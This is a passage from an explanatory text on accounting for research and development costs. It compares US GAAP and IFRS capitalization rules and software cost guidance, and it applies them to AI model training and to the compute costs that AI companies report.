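The follow-up study is the hardest of the three to classify. It is a compliance cost because the regulator requires the company to keep checking that the monitor is accurate. The company also hopes to use the data to win approval for detecting irregular heartbeats, which would make the study research. The $200,000 is a shared cost because the same patients and readings serve both purposes.

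The costs that clearly belong to research total $2.08 million. The company reports $2.18 million if it includes the lowest reasonable amount for each disputed item, and $2.78 million, or 28 percent more, if it includes the highest.

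## Capitalizing development costs under international standards

The monitor maker paid its engineers $900,000 this year to design the wrist monitor. It expenses all of that pay under US GAAP, but under IFRS it might have to record part of it as an asset. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), usually called IAS 38, requires companies to expense research costs but capitalize development costs once a project meets six conditions.

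A company using IFRS therefore has to separate research from development, while a US company can mostly keep them as one total. IAS 38 defines the two much as ASC 730 does, but it puts the boundary at the point where the company chooses a design. The monitor maker is doing research while it compares three ways of measuring blood pressure at the wrist, and development once it picks one and starts building and testing it. If it can't tell the two phases apart, it has to treat the whole project as research.

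A project in development still has to pass the six conditions. The company must demonstrate:

1. that it is technically feasible to complete the asset;
2. that it intends to complete the asset and use or sell it;
3. that it is able to use or sell it;
4. how the asset will probably produce economic benefits, for instance because a market for it exists;
5. that it has the technical, financial and other resources to complete the asset and use or sell it;
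6. that it can reliably measure what it spends on developing the asset.

Companies can often meet the last two of the six IAS 38 criteria easily. A business plan or a lender's indication that it will fund the project can support the claim that adequate resources are available, and an ordinary costing system is often enough to measure the costs reliably. The criteria for technical feasibility and probable future economic benefits require a forecast. The list closely resembles the one that Gellein and Newman proposed and FASB rejected.

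A company capitalizes development costs only from the date the project meets all six conditions. Costs expensed before then remain expenses, even if the project succeeds. In an example from the IASB, a company spends 1,000 in one year on a new production process, 900 of it before December 1, when the process first meets the conditions. It expenses the 900 and records an asset of 100. The next year it spends another 2,000, which brings the asset's cost to 2,100. It estimates that it can recover only 1,900, so it writes off 200. It may later have to reverse that write-off if the prospects improve.

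### Why a car qualifies and a drug usually doesn't

Carmakers often capitalize development costs, while drug companies rarely do so before a drug is approved. A carmaker designing a new model already knows how to build cars, has factories and dealers, and can forecast sales from the previous model. It may meet all six conditions when its board approves the model, years before it sells the first car. A drug company can't show that its product will work until the trials are over, and it can't sell the drug without a regulator's permission. By then it has spent most of the money, and under IAS 38 it can't capitalize costs it has already expensed.

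Suppose a carmaker and a drug company each spend $200 million a year for five years on one product. If the carmaker meets the conditions after two years, it capitalizes $600 million. If the drug company wins approval three months before the work ends, it capitalizes at most $50 million. The capitalized amounts differ by at least $550 million because the carmaker could demonstrate success earlier, even though the drug may well be more valuable.

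British companies show the same pattern. Ryu and Zarowin (2024), in *Can the Stock Market Capitalize R&D Expenditures?*, studied companies around Britain's move to IFRS, which began in 2005. Some companies kept expensing all their research and development spending. Those in health care in particular explained in their accounts that future benefits were too uncertain to meet the conditions for capitalizing. Companies that had to start capitalizing put an average of 36 percent of that spending on the balance sheet in their first three years under IFRS.

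### Five years under both rules

Suppose a company starts its research program in year 1 and spends 100 a year, 40 of it on development that meets the six conditions. It amortizes each year's 40 over four years, starting the following year.

| Year | US expense | IFRS: expensed at once | IFRS: amortization | IFRS: total charge | IFRS: asset at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
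| 2 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

A reader who saw only the IFRS charge would think the company had expanded its research by two-thirds in five years, when spending never changed. Actual spending is the total charge minus the amortization plus the newly capitalized costs. For year 3, that is 80 minus 20 plus 40, or 100.

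From year 5, the two rules give the same charge only if spending stays level. If spending grows, the IFRS charge is lower than the US expense because amortization reflects the smaller budgets of earlier years. The gap settles at about 8 percent of the US expense when spending grows by 10 percent a year, and is about 24 percent when it grows by 50 percent.

If the company instead closes its laboratories at the end of year 5, its US expense drops to zero in year 6, while under IFRS it still charges 40 that year, then 30, 20 and 10 in the following three. The total expense over the nine years is 500 under both rules. But anyone who read the IFRS charge as a sign of current research would think the work had continued for four years after it ended.

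Failed projects also appear differently in the accounts. Suppose spending continues, but a project on which the company capitalized 30 in year 5 collapses before the year ends. The company writes off the 30, and its charge for the year jumps from 100 to 130. The charge then falls to 92.5 in each of the next four years because there is less left to amortize. A US company with the same failed project reports 100 every year, so its accounts don't show the failure. Shareholders may dislike the jump, but they learn of the failure from it.

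### Does capitalizing tell investors anything?

Managers know more than investors do about whether a project is close to working. If managers can capitalize its costs only after it passes a test, investors can infer some of what managers know from the size of the asset. Managers can also capitalize costs to raise reported profit. Both effects are probably real, and the British data contain evidence of each.

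Before IFRS, British companies could choose whether to capitalize development costs that met essentially the same conditions as those in IFRS. Ryu and Zarowin compared 86 companies that had always expensed development costs but had to start capitalizing under IFRS with 104 that expensed them both before and after the change. The first group evidently had qualifying development before the change, because their first IFRS accounts had to show what they would have capitalized the year before. The study examined whether investors could tell the two groups apart while both were expensing everything.

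To find out, the researchers estimated how much extra stock market value went with an extra pound of research and development spending, allowing for the company's other earnings. They used three years on each side of the change:

| | Before IFRS | Under IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had to start capitalizing | £2.79 | £1.98 |
| Companies that went on expensing | £2.61 | −£0.03 |

Before the switch to IFRS, the gap between the groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under IFRS, it was about £2 and statistically significant. Share prices of the capitalizing companies also came to reflect more of their next two or three years' earnings, relative to the other group. Ryu and Zarowin conclude that investors had assumed both groups had promising projects until IFRS required one to capitalize and barred the other from doing so.

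The gap opened mostly because investors put a much lower value on the expensing companies' research. Ryu and Zarowin caution against comparing the two periods directly, because interest rates and growth forecasts also changed. The expensing group also consists of companies whose projects never passed the test for capitalization in three years under IFRS, so the lower value may partly reflect projects that were going badly, which investors could have learned about from other sources.

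At the companies that started capitalizing, each capitalized pound was associated with £6.35 of extra market value and each expensed pound with £0.93. That difference could have little to do with accounting, because a company capitalizes when a project starts to succeed, and good news about the project would raise the share price under any rule. Ryu and Zarowin found some evidence against this explanation. In the last year before IFRS, investors did not put a higher value on the costs that companies later showed would have qualified for capitalization, though the sample for that test was small.

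Companies might also have shifted their budgets toward work that qualified for capitalization. The capitalized share rose from 23 percent in the last year before IFRS to an average of 36 percent in the first three years under it. Ryu and Zarowin calculate that the share would have had to rise by 17 percentage points to explain the new gap. But their formula gives the level of the share rather than the increase, and their own estimates imply a required rise of about 34 points. The correction helps their argument, though the 13-point rise could still account for nearly 40 percent of the gap.

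Some of that rise may have come from managers using their discretion to increase reported profits. Ryu and Zarowin cite a 2023 study, which they wrote with Dennis Oswald, showing that companies that had to switch capitalized a larger share of their spending when this would avoid a loss. The same companies became less likely to cut research to reach a profit target. Suppose the monitor maker is heading for a loss of $50,000 and spends $75,000 a month on design. Deciding that the wrist monitor became feasible one month earlier turns the loss into a profit of $25,000. An auditor can ask for evidence of feasibility, but would find it hard to prove which month was right.

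Some professional investors are wary of capitalized development costs. The IASB's *Exploring user information needs* (2026), a set of staff papers, reports on 22 discussions the board's staff held with stock analysts, five of them in groups. Some analysts said they treat capitalized development costs as an expense. One does this for every capitalized cost because companies explain so little about their reasons for capitalizing, and another treats a change in a company's threshold for capitalizing as a warning sign. Some would not take capitalization as reliable evidence that a project was succeeding, since managers tend to be optimistic.

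The analysts' distrust may be consistent with the British results. Analysts have to value individual companies, and capitalization can be informative across 86 companies but still be a poor guide to any one of them. The discussions are also a small set of opinions, and the share prices date from 2002 to 2010.

The evidence on lenders is harder to reconcile. Ryu and Zarowin found that companies that had to start capitalizing development costs then borrowed more, relative to other companies, by about 2 percent of total assets. That is large compared with average debt of around 6 percent of total assets, but it is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test. Several European credit analysts told IASB staff in April 2026 that credit analysts tend to ignore capitalized intangibles or deduct them from a company's net worth. Lenders may use the information about the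 projects without counting the asset as security.

In 2008, the accounting professors Douglas Skinner and Baruch Lev disagreed about whether companies could inform investors about promising projects without capitalizing development costs. Skinner thought voluntary disclosure would be enough, while Lev thought capitalization revealed inside information that investors would otherwise lack. The British results favor Lev's view, because companies with qualifying projects had been free to discuss them for years and investors still didn't value their research more highly. Some technology analysts told the IASB's staff that companies tend to volunteer details only when the details make them look strong.

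### Why the two sets of rules never converged

FASB and the IASB began trying to align their standards in 2002. According to Wiley Accounting Updates, which summarizes an article by the accounting writer Tom Selling, research and development was a high priority because the differences looked straightforward. In February 2006 the boards agreed to decide by December 2007 whether to take on a joint project on intangible assets. Staff of the Australian Accounting Standards Board drafted the proposal, acknowledged that its main version was ambitious, and offered narrower alternatives, including a project on disclosure alone. Both boards took up the question that December, but in 2010 they still had no consensus on research costs. FASB objected that the IASB's approach made companies less comparable.

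FASB had raised the same objection in 1974, and it is valid, since two companies with identical projects can report different figures under IFRS if their managers judge feasibility differently. But US GAAP also has a comparability problem, because a company about to launch a successful product and one whose project is hopeless report the same expense if they spend the same amount. The IASB's rule distinguishes between those two companies but relies on their managers' judgment. More negotiation wouldn't have removed that trade-off, and letting companies choose, as Britain once did, would have allowed both problems.

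Agreement would also have required one board to reverse itself. Either FASB would have had to adopt the sort of conditions it had rejected, or the IASB would have had to tell companies to remove assets that met its own definition. Few people who use accounts were asking for either change. When the IASB staff asked analysts about recording more internally developed intangibles as assets, almost all showed little interest, and some preferred to expense everything. One worried that large write-offs would penalize managers for taking sensible risks. Another pointed to a company whose write-down of some older brands had alerted shareholders that it had neglected those brands. The company could write them down only because it had bought them and so had them on its balance sheet.

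### What the two boards were doing in 2026

FASB reopened the question on December 19, 2024, with an invitation to comment, *Recognition of Intangibles*. The board asked whether there was a widespread need to change the accounting for intangibles and, if so, which intangibles to start with. Board member Fred Cannon had already said that a broad project was not achievable because intangibles range from films to human capital, according to Thomson Reuters' *Intangibles Too Broad to Tackle Holistically, Targeted Disclosures Possible, FASB Signals*.

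Most of the 43 response letters supported Cannon's position. The FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025) reports minimal support for recording internally developed intangibles as assets. Most respondents were satisfied with the US definition of research and development, though they disagreed about how to account for development costs. Investors wanted to keep the current treatment and get more detailed figures. BDO saw no need for a broad project and suggested starting with unfinished research that companies buy from others. The financial reporting committee of IMA (2025), an association of management accountants, supported a phased project.

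FASB discussed its staff's research on May 13, 2026, and accounts of the meeting differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported that the board voted against adding a research and development project to its agenda. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) says the board made no decisions on intangibles and gave its staff suggestions for further research. Either way, the board did not start writing a new rule. According to Deloitte, FASB's staff continued to study the definition of research and development, the scope of ASC 730 and what companies should disclose.

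The IASB has committed to further work on intangibles, but it is moving slowly. In May 2025 it began studying what investors need to know about intangibles and whether its definition of an intangible asset suits newer kinds. It will begin a broader review of when companies should capitalize costs only after this work has progressed. The board discussed the project in January, May and July 2026 but was not asked to make any decisions. The July discussion covered how customers should account for licensed intellectual property, with cloud software as the test case. In October 2025, IASB staff were still working out whether AI and data would also make useful test cases.

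In their paper on the project's direction, IASB staff lean toward checking for fatal flaws in IAS 38's existing conditions for capitalizing development costs, rather than designing new ones from scratch. They acknowledge that there is little demand for more capitalization, but think better conditions might make companies' judgments more consistent.

Analysts mostly asked for more disclosure. Many wanted companies to explain which costs they capitalize and why, and some wanted a reconciliation showing how much of total spending was expensed and how much was capitalized. That would spare readers the arithmetic in the five-year example. Most analysts accepted that a breakdown by project could help competitors, and some suggested that companies instead report the share of spending on their five largest projects. The IASB plans to work on disclosure only after the first two pieces of work are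 further along, partly because any change in what companies capitalize could force it to rewrite the disclosure rules again.

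## Software and AI model training costs

In 1974 FASB refused to let companies capitalize development costs that met certain conditions, but in 1985 it adopted such conditions for software. Since then, US companies have had to capitalize part of their software spending, and the amount depends on whether they plan to sell the software or use it themselves. AI companies have to apply these rules to their models, although the rules have no special provisions for trained models.

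### Software to sell and software to use

The 1985 rule, now ASC 985-20, covers software that a company sells, leases or licenses to others. The company expenses development costs as research and development until it establishes technological feasibility, meaning it has done enough planning, design, coding and testing to show that the product can meet its specifications. It can establish this with a detailed program design whose high-risk problems it has resolved or, without such a design, with a tested working model. After that point, it capitalizes the costs of the remaining coding and testing until the product is ready for release, then amortizes the asset, normally as a cost of sales.

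Suppose a company spends $10 million developing tax software, evenly over ten months. If it finishes a detailed design after four months, it capitalizes $6 million. If it skips the detailed design and has a working model after nine months, it capitalizes $1 million. A company can therefore organize its work so that nearly all its software spending stays in research expense.

The AICPA issued the rules for internal-use software in 1998, according to Grant Thornton's *Improvements to accounting for internal use software*. The rules divide a project into three stages. A company expenses the cost of the preliminary stage, when it compares approaches and suppliers. It capitalizes most of the cost of the development stage, when it designs, codes and tests the software. Once the software is running, it expenses maintenance and staff training. If the tax program were for the company's own accountants,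 and the company settled on an approach after two months, it would capitalize about $8 million.

Software that customers use over the internet usually falls under the internal-use rules, even though the company earns money from it. The rules for software sold to customers apply only if the customer has a contractual right to take a copy without a significant penalty and could feasibly run it or hire someone else to run it. Under the stage-based rules, the same tax program could produce an asset of $1 million if the company sold copies and $8 million if it sold access through a website.

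Most AI companies sell access to their models. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its industry code as 7372, which the SEC uses for prepackaged software, but customers reach the Claude models through Anthropic's own services or cloud platforms. The internal-use rules therefore fit best. A company that licensed its model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves) for customers to run on their own machines might fall under the 1985 rule instead.

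### What ASU 2025-06 changes

The three stages suit a company that decides what to build, builds it and then uses it. Many software teams now write a small piece, test it, change their minds and write the next piece, so they may never finish a recognizable preliminary stage. FASB responded on September 18, 2025, with Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2025-06. As Deloitte explains, the update removes every reference to development stages from the internal-use software rules. It also brings the separate guidance on website costs into those rules.

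RSM's *Accounting for software costs* (2025) sets out the new test. In practice, a company can work through it in four steps:

1. Management authorizes the project and commits to funding it. The company expenses any costs before that point.
2. The company checks whether the software depends on technological innovations or on novel, unique or unproven features. If it does, the company keeps expensing costs until coding and testing have resolved the uncertainty about them.
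3. The company checks whether it has identified the software's significant performance requirements. If it hasn't, or if it is still substantially revising them, it keeps expensing costs.
4. If neither kind of uncertainty remains, the company judges whether it will probably complete the software and use it as intended. If so, it starts capitalizing.

The middle two steps are the test for "significant development uncertainty". EY's *FASB modernizes guidance on accounting for internal-use software* (2025) quotes the update, which defines performance requirements as what a company needs the software to do, such as its functions or features. A company that has only the color of a button left to decide has identified its significant requirements, but one still deciding whether its software should answer customers' questions or only pass them to staff probably hasn't.

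A company can start capitalizing the cost of low-risk software soon after it approves the project's budget. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* gives the example of a standard system for managing finances and operations that many other companies have already installed. With riskier software, the company may have to wait until it has written and tested the difficult parts, and it can't later capitalize what it spent before then.

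Crowe also notes that the new wording resembles the technological feasibility test for software to be sold. That fits one purpose of the change, which KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026) describes as bringing the accounting for hosted software closer to that for licensed software. FASB doesn't expect capitalization to change much for most internal-use software. The difference should be largest for novel software, because a company could previously settle on an approach long before it knew whether it would work.

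The update takes effect for annual periods beginning after December 15, 2027, so a company with a calendar year must adopt it in 2028. According to Quantify's *ASU 2025-06*, companies may adopt it early, and they can apply it only to future costs, restate earlier years, or use a modified method. The modified method removes from the balance sheet the costs of unfinished projects that passed the old test but fail the new one. Because early adoption is optional, two AI companies doing the same work may use different tests until 2028.

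### The costs of building and running a model

An AI company runs many experiments before it commits to a large training run. After that run, it fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it can do or how it behaves. Customers then use the model. The table shows how the rules apply to the main costs of these stages, assuming a hosted model and the new test.

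| Cost | Usual treatment | Where the company has a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments | Research expense at once | Whether a failed attempt is separate from the run that later succeeded |
| Final training run | Research expense until testing resolves the uncertainty, then possibly an asset | The date on which that happens |
| Later fine-tuning | Expense, unless it adds new functions and passes the test for an asset | What counts as a new function |
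| Purchased data | Asset if it has an alternative future use, otherwise research expense | Which future uses the company has planned, and how long the data will last |
| Owned chips | Asset, with depreciation charged to research or cost of revenue according to use | Useful life, and how to divide the chips' time |
| Rented compute | Expense as capacity becomes available, or spread over time if the contract is a lease | How to price and divide the capacity |
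| Serving customers | Cost of revenue | Where to put free users and the company's own staff |

The largest experiments can be expensive without producing a usable model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to research and development (R&D), and that the final training runs of released models used a minority of that R&D compute. If other companies divide their compute similarly, they would still expense most of their R&D compute immediately even if they capitalized final training runs.

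The accounting for the final training run depends on when the company knows the model will work. Developers can predict some things early. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes forecasting the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A company could argue from results like this that its approach was proven before the expensive run began, so it should capitalize nearly all of the run's cost.

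But customers care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write reliable code or review a contract, and according to the same report, some abilities remained hard to predict. If those abilities are the significant performance requirements, the company may not resolve the uncertainty until it tests the trained model, after paying for most of the compute. This reading seems better for a model meant to outperform every earlier one. The case for capitalizing costs earlier is much stronger for a small model trained by a familiar method to do a familiar task.

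A company also has to expense the cost of software it builds for a particular research project as research, even if the software has an alternative future use. A model that exists only to generate training examples for its successor would probably fall under this rule. But many models both answer customers and help staff build the next model.

Under the internal-use software rules, a company can capitalize the cost of fine-tuning a model only if the upgrade lets the model do something it couldn't do before. Teaching a model to operate a spreadsheet might qualify, while training it to stop making up references looks like maintenance. Teaching it to refuse dangerous requests is hard to classify, because the training adds refusals and removes the model's tendency to comply. A company that can't separate minor upgrades from maintenance at a reasonable cost has to expense both.

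A company can record training data as an asset only if the data passes the test described earlier for purchased research assets. Suppose a company pays $30 million for the permanent right to train on a publisher's archive. If it has planned three models that will use the archive, it can record the $30 million as an asset and amortize it. If the license covers a single training run, the $30 million is a research expense. Paying people to write or grade example answers is normally an expense too, because the company is buying a research service.

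### How the way a company gets its chips changes the research line

A company that buys chips records an asset and charges depreciation to research while the chips train models, then to cost of revenue while they serve customers. The annual charge depends on how long the company expects to use them. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, according to its 2024 annual report, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, starting in January 2025. For $1 billion of chips with no resale value, the annual charge is $167 million if the company expects to use them for six years, or $333 million if it expects to use them for three.

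The accounting for rented compute depends on the contract. If a company controls particular machines for a fixed period, it has a lease. Otherwise, it is buying a service, which it expenses as capacity becomes available. Under an operating lease, the company reports a single expense that is the same each year. Under a finance lease, which resembles buying the machines with borrowed money, it reports amortization and interest separately, and the interest usually appears lower on the income statement, outside research.

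Suppose a company leases a cluster of chips for five years at $250 million a year and uses it only for research. Under an operating lease, the company records $250 million a year as research expense. Under a finance lease with an interest rate of 8 percent, it records about $200 million a year as research expense and an average of about $50 million a year as interest. Reported research expense is a fifth lower under the finance lease, although the company pays the same rent.

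A company's ability to capitalize a training run might depend on whether it owns or rents the chips. The internal-use rules allow a company to capitalize the direct cost of outside services but not its own overhead. Rented compute fits the description of an outside service fairly well. Depreciation on the company's own chips looks more like overhead, though a company that dedicated a cluster to one model could argue that the depreciation was a direct cost. Read literally, the rules could produce the odd result that the same training run creates an asset on rented chips and an expense on owned ones.

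A company that knows what it spent on chips must still divide that cost between research and serving customers. Machine logs can show how many hours each activity used, but not what price to assign to each hour. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company in that position could apply one average price to all its compute, or assign the more expensive hours to whichever activity made them necessary.

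How a company allocates computing costs between research and customers can double its reported research expense. Suppose it pays $1 billion for 100 units of capacity under long contracts and $500 million for another 20 units at short notice, and its researchers use 20 units. Research costs $250 million at the average price, $500 million if the company assigns the short-notice units to research, and $200 million if it assigns them to customers.

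Companies also have to decide how to classify the cost of computing capacity they don't use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline leasing aircraft, because it typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has to pay whether or not it fills it. They also note that the filing doesn't give the share of contracted capacity that suppliers have delivered or that Anthropic is using. The cost of spare machines belongs with serving customers if a company reserved them in case demand rose, but the company could just as reasonably call it research if its researchers would have used them had an experiment been ready.

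The cost of running a model can also be hard to classify. A company might treat the compute for free users as a cost of revenue, or as marketing, because a free service attracts paying customers. When its own engineers use the model to write code for the next model, the compute is a research cost, even though the machines do the same work for customers.

### Is a trained model an asset?

A trained model fits FASB's definition of an asset quite well. It can bring in revenue for months, and the company can prevent others from using it by keeping the weights secret. Its cost is easier to measure than that of most research because suppliers meter the compute. Expensing the training run records the whole cost before the model earns anything, so later periods show its revenue but none of its training cost. A company can therefore look unprofitable just because it is investing in a larger successor.

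A company that buys an AI developer records the developer's model as an asset, even if the developer had not. The same applies to a drug acquired in a takeover.

The usual argument against capitalizing training costs is that models don't last. A better model, from the same company or a competitor, can take most of an older model's customers within a year, and prices fall in the meantime. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, though total revenue still rose by 47 percent. A company that capitalized its models would have to guess how long they would remain useful and would probably have to write some off early.

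The choice between expensing and capitalizing training costs still matters while spending grows, even if models have short lives and the capitalized asset is small relative to total spending over many years. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training in one year, $3 billion in the next and $9 billion in the third, and each model earns revenue only in the year after its training. If the company expenses training, it charges $9 billion in the third year. If it capitalizes training and amortizes each model over its year of use, it charges only the $3 billion spent the year before, so its third-year profit is $6 billion higher.

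The objection that models don't have clear boundaries is harder to answer. Developers may start a new model from an old one's weights, train it on the old one's answers or reuse methods from a failed run. The old model then contributes to revenue after customers have stopped using it, but no record shows how much. The company would also have to decide whether the asset includes the cost of the many experiments that showed which training run to attempt. Including it would make the asset reflect the real cost of finding a good model, but would also count failures as part of the cost of a success, which FASB refused to allow in 1974.

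An AI model is probably an economic asset, but on balance, expensing most of its cost is still more reliable than capitalizing it, because evidence that a new kind of model works tends to arrive after the company has spent the money. Managers would also have a strong reason to start capitalizing costs earlier if they could choose the date. Investors who want to know whether a model paid for itself would learn more from separate figures for its training cost and revenue than from an amortized balance.

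### One training run under three treatments

A hypothetical AI company has annual revenue of $5 billion. Its annual pre-tax profit is $1.5 billion, after $500 million of other research expense but before the cost of one new training run. It spends $1 billion on the run in year 1, all of it on compute rented as a service, and customers use the model throughout years 2 and 3.

Under the first treatment, the company expenses the whole run as research. Under the second, it decides that testing resolved the uncertainty after it had spent $800 million, and it capitalizes the last $200 million. Under the third, it capitalizes all $1 billion, which would require it to pass the test before the run began. It amortizes any asset over two years as a cost of revenue. In millions of dollars:

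| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, all expensed | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Profit, last 200 capitalized | 700 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| Profit, all capitalized | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Research expense, all expensed | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Research expense, last 200 capitalized | 1,300 | 500 | 500 | 2,300 |
| Research expense, all capitalized | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

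The two treatments produce the same total profit but different total research expense. If the company capitalizes the training run and later charges the amortization to cost of revenue, $1 billion of research spending never appears as research expense. In year 1, research expense is 30 percent of revenue if the company expenses everything and 10 percent if it capitalizes the whole run. Charging the amortization to research would include the missing $1 billion, but the company would then report research expense of $1 billion in each of years 2 and 3, twice what it spent on research in those years.

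If a competitor's model makes this one worthless at the end of year 2, the company that capitalized the full cost also writes off the remaining $500 million. Its year 2 profit falls to $500 million and its year 3 profit rises to $1.5 billion. The company that expensed everything reports no change except for any lost revenue.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic groups its largest cost, compute and infrastructure, by nature. This cost was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, just over half of the company's operating expenses of about $17 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) also lists $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else. None of these three lines is labeled as research, so readers can't calculate the cost of research from them.

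ASC 730 still requires Anthropic to disclose a research total, but a company with no research line on its income statement can put the figure in the notes. Neither Franzen's account of the October filing nor Sacra's figures from the November amendment include that total or split compute between training and serving. Both summaries concentrate on revenue, losses and commitments, so the omission is only weak evidence that the notes lack these figures. The compute line combines training and serving. Sacra warns that it includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin.

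The amendment added third-quarter results, which show how much this line item can vary. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the compute figures for the first and second quarters of 2026 are approximate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.38 | 0.9 | $2.51 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.4 | $0.72 |
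| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | $0.58 |

In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) cites the fall in compute cost per dollar of revenue from $2.51 to 48 cents as evidence that revenue now outpaces compute costs. The fall supports that claim, but it doesn't show whether serving a customer became cheaper or training costs grew more slowly than sales. If Anthropic had spent $2 billion less on training in the third quarter, its compute cost would have fallen from 58 to 46 cents per dollar of revenue, with no improvement in serving. Anthropic calls the inverse of this ratio "compute efficiency", according to Tully, and a cut in research would raise it.

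Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* links Anthropic to an 85 percent margin, which seems to be a narrower measure. Subtracting all compute costs from second-quarter revenue left only 52 percent of it, so an 85 percent margin would have to exclude much of the compute, presumably including training. If 85 percent were the margin on serving customers in that quarter, serving would have cost no more than about $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion spent on compute. The headline figure comes without a definition or a period, so this estimate assumes both.

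Anthropic's compute expense will also become harder to compare with earlier periods. The company spent $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, but Franzen reports that one of its new leases requires about $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest, or about $25 billion a year once all the equipment is in place. Other companies owe much of the debt that finances such equipment. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, and the details are spread across four other companies' filings.

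Anthropic's commitments are a poor substitute for the missing research figure because the company can decide later how much of the capacity it has agreed to pay for will train models. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion as of and after September 30, 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra puts the amount due within the following 12 months at $69.8 billion.

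OpenAI has not filed public accounts with the SEC, but The Information reported in 2025 that the company had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, against revenue of $4.3 billion. A research expense larger than revenue is plausible for a company training models well ahead of its sales, but these figures can't be checked against a published accounting policy.

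Alphabet and Meta report research and development as a separate line because they group their operating costs by function. For 2024, Alphabet reported $49.3 billion, or 14 percent of revenue, and Meta reported $43.9 billion, or 27 percent. These totals combine AI work with work on advertising systems, phones, headsets and other products. Alphabet's results by business segment separate out its AI work slightly more. Alphabet includes the cost of developing its general AI models, along with various other corporate costs, in a group of company-wide activities that lost $10.5 billion in 2024.

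Alphabet and Meta also own much of their computing equipment, so the cost of a chip bought for research is spread over several years of research expense. Anthropic rents cloud capacity and has mostly recorded the cost as an expense as soon as the capacity was available. When companies are adding capacity quickly, the same expansion in training would therefore raise Anthropic's expenses faster than Alphabet's or Meta's. Alphabet and Meta also don't report how much of their research expense goes to AI, and Anthropic's compute figure doesn't separate research from other uses.

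## New rules that break expenses into smaller parts

Two recent FASB rules require public companies to publish more detail about their expenses. One covers expense figures that a company's top decision maker regularly receives, and the other covers what the company bought. Investors mostly wanted a breakdown of the cost of sales and administrative expenses, but both rules can also apply to research.

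### Expenses the top decision maker sees

US public companies report results for each segment, a part of the business that the company's "chief operating decision maker" reviews separately. This is the person or group that allocates resources and judges performance, often the chief executive. Investors could usually see a segment's revenue and profit but little about the expenses in between. FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023), also called ASU 2023-07, requires a company to disclose any segment expense that meets four conditions:

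| Condition | Meaning | Research figure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a segment | The decision maker gets the figure for that segment | One research total for a company with several segments |
| It is regularly provided | The figure is in the reports or dashboards the decision maker routinely gets | A single analysis prepared for one meeting |
| It is part of segment profit | The company deducts the expense in calculating the segment profit it reports | Research that the company deducts only at head office |
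| It is significant | Omitting it could change investors' decisions about the company | A minor project |

FASB didn't define "regularly provided". Some companies wanted the rule to cover only figures that the decision maker regularly reviews, since executives receive much more than they read. The Board refused because companies might then disclose less.

A company can't avoid disclosure by giving the decision maker a percentage instead of an amount. Suppose the chief executive's monthly report shows that a segment had revenue of $400 million and spent 30 percent of it on research. The $120 million is easy to compute, so the company must disclose it if it is significant.

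The company combines the segment's remaining expenses and any other gains and losses into an amount called "other segment items" and describes what that amount contains. If it discloses no significant expenses for a segment, it must also explain what expense information the decision maker uses instead, such as budgets or company-wide totals.

The rule also covers companies with only one segment, about a third of public companies. The older rules hadn't made clear whether most segment disclosures applied to them. Including them gives companies less reason to avoid disclosing expenses by combining their segments into one.

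In one of FASB's examples, a company starts including each segment's research expense in the regular reports to its decision maker. If the expense is significant, the company must disclose it and, where practicable, recalculate the earlier years shown in its accounts. A company could presumably end the disclosure by removing the figure from those reports, but its chief executive would then have to run the business without that information.

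Segment research figures may not add up to the company's total research expense. Internal reports can use different accounting methods, and the same type of cost can appear in more than one category. FASB therefore doesn't require companies to reconcile segment expenses with the income statement.

### What the segment rule has added so far

The rule took effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2023. Half of the companies that commented on FASB's proposal had expected to disclose more segment expenses. SEC staff made compliance with the rule a priority in their 2024 reviews of company filings, according to EY (2024).

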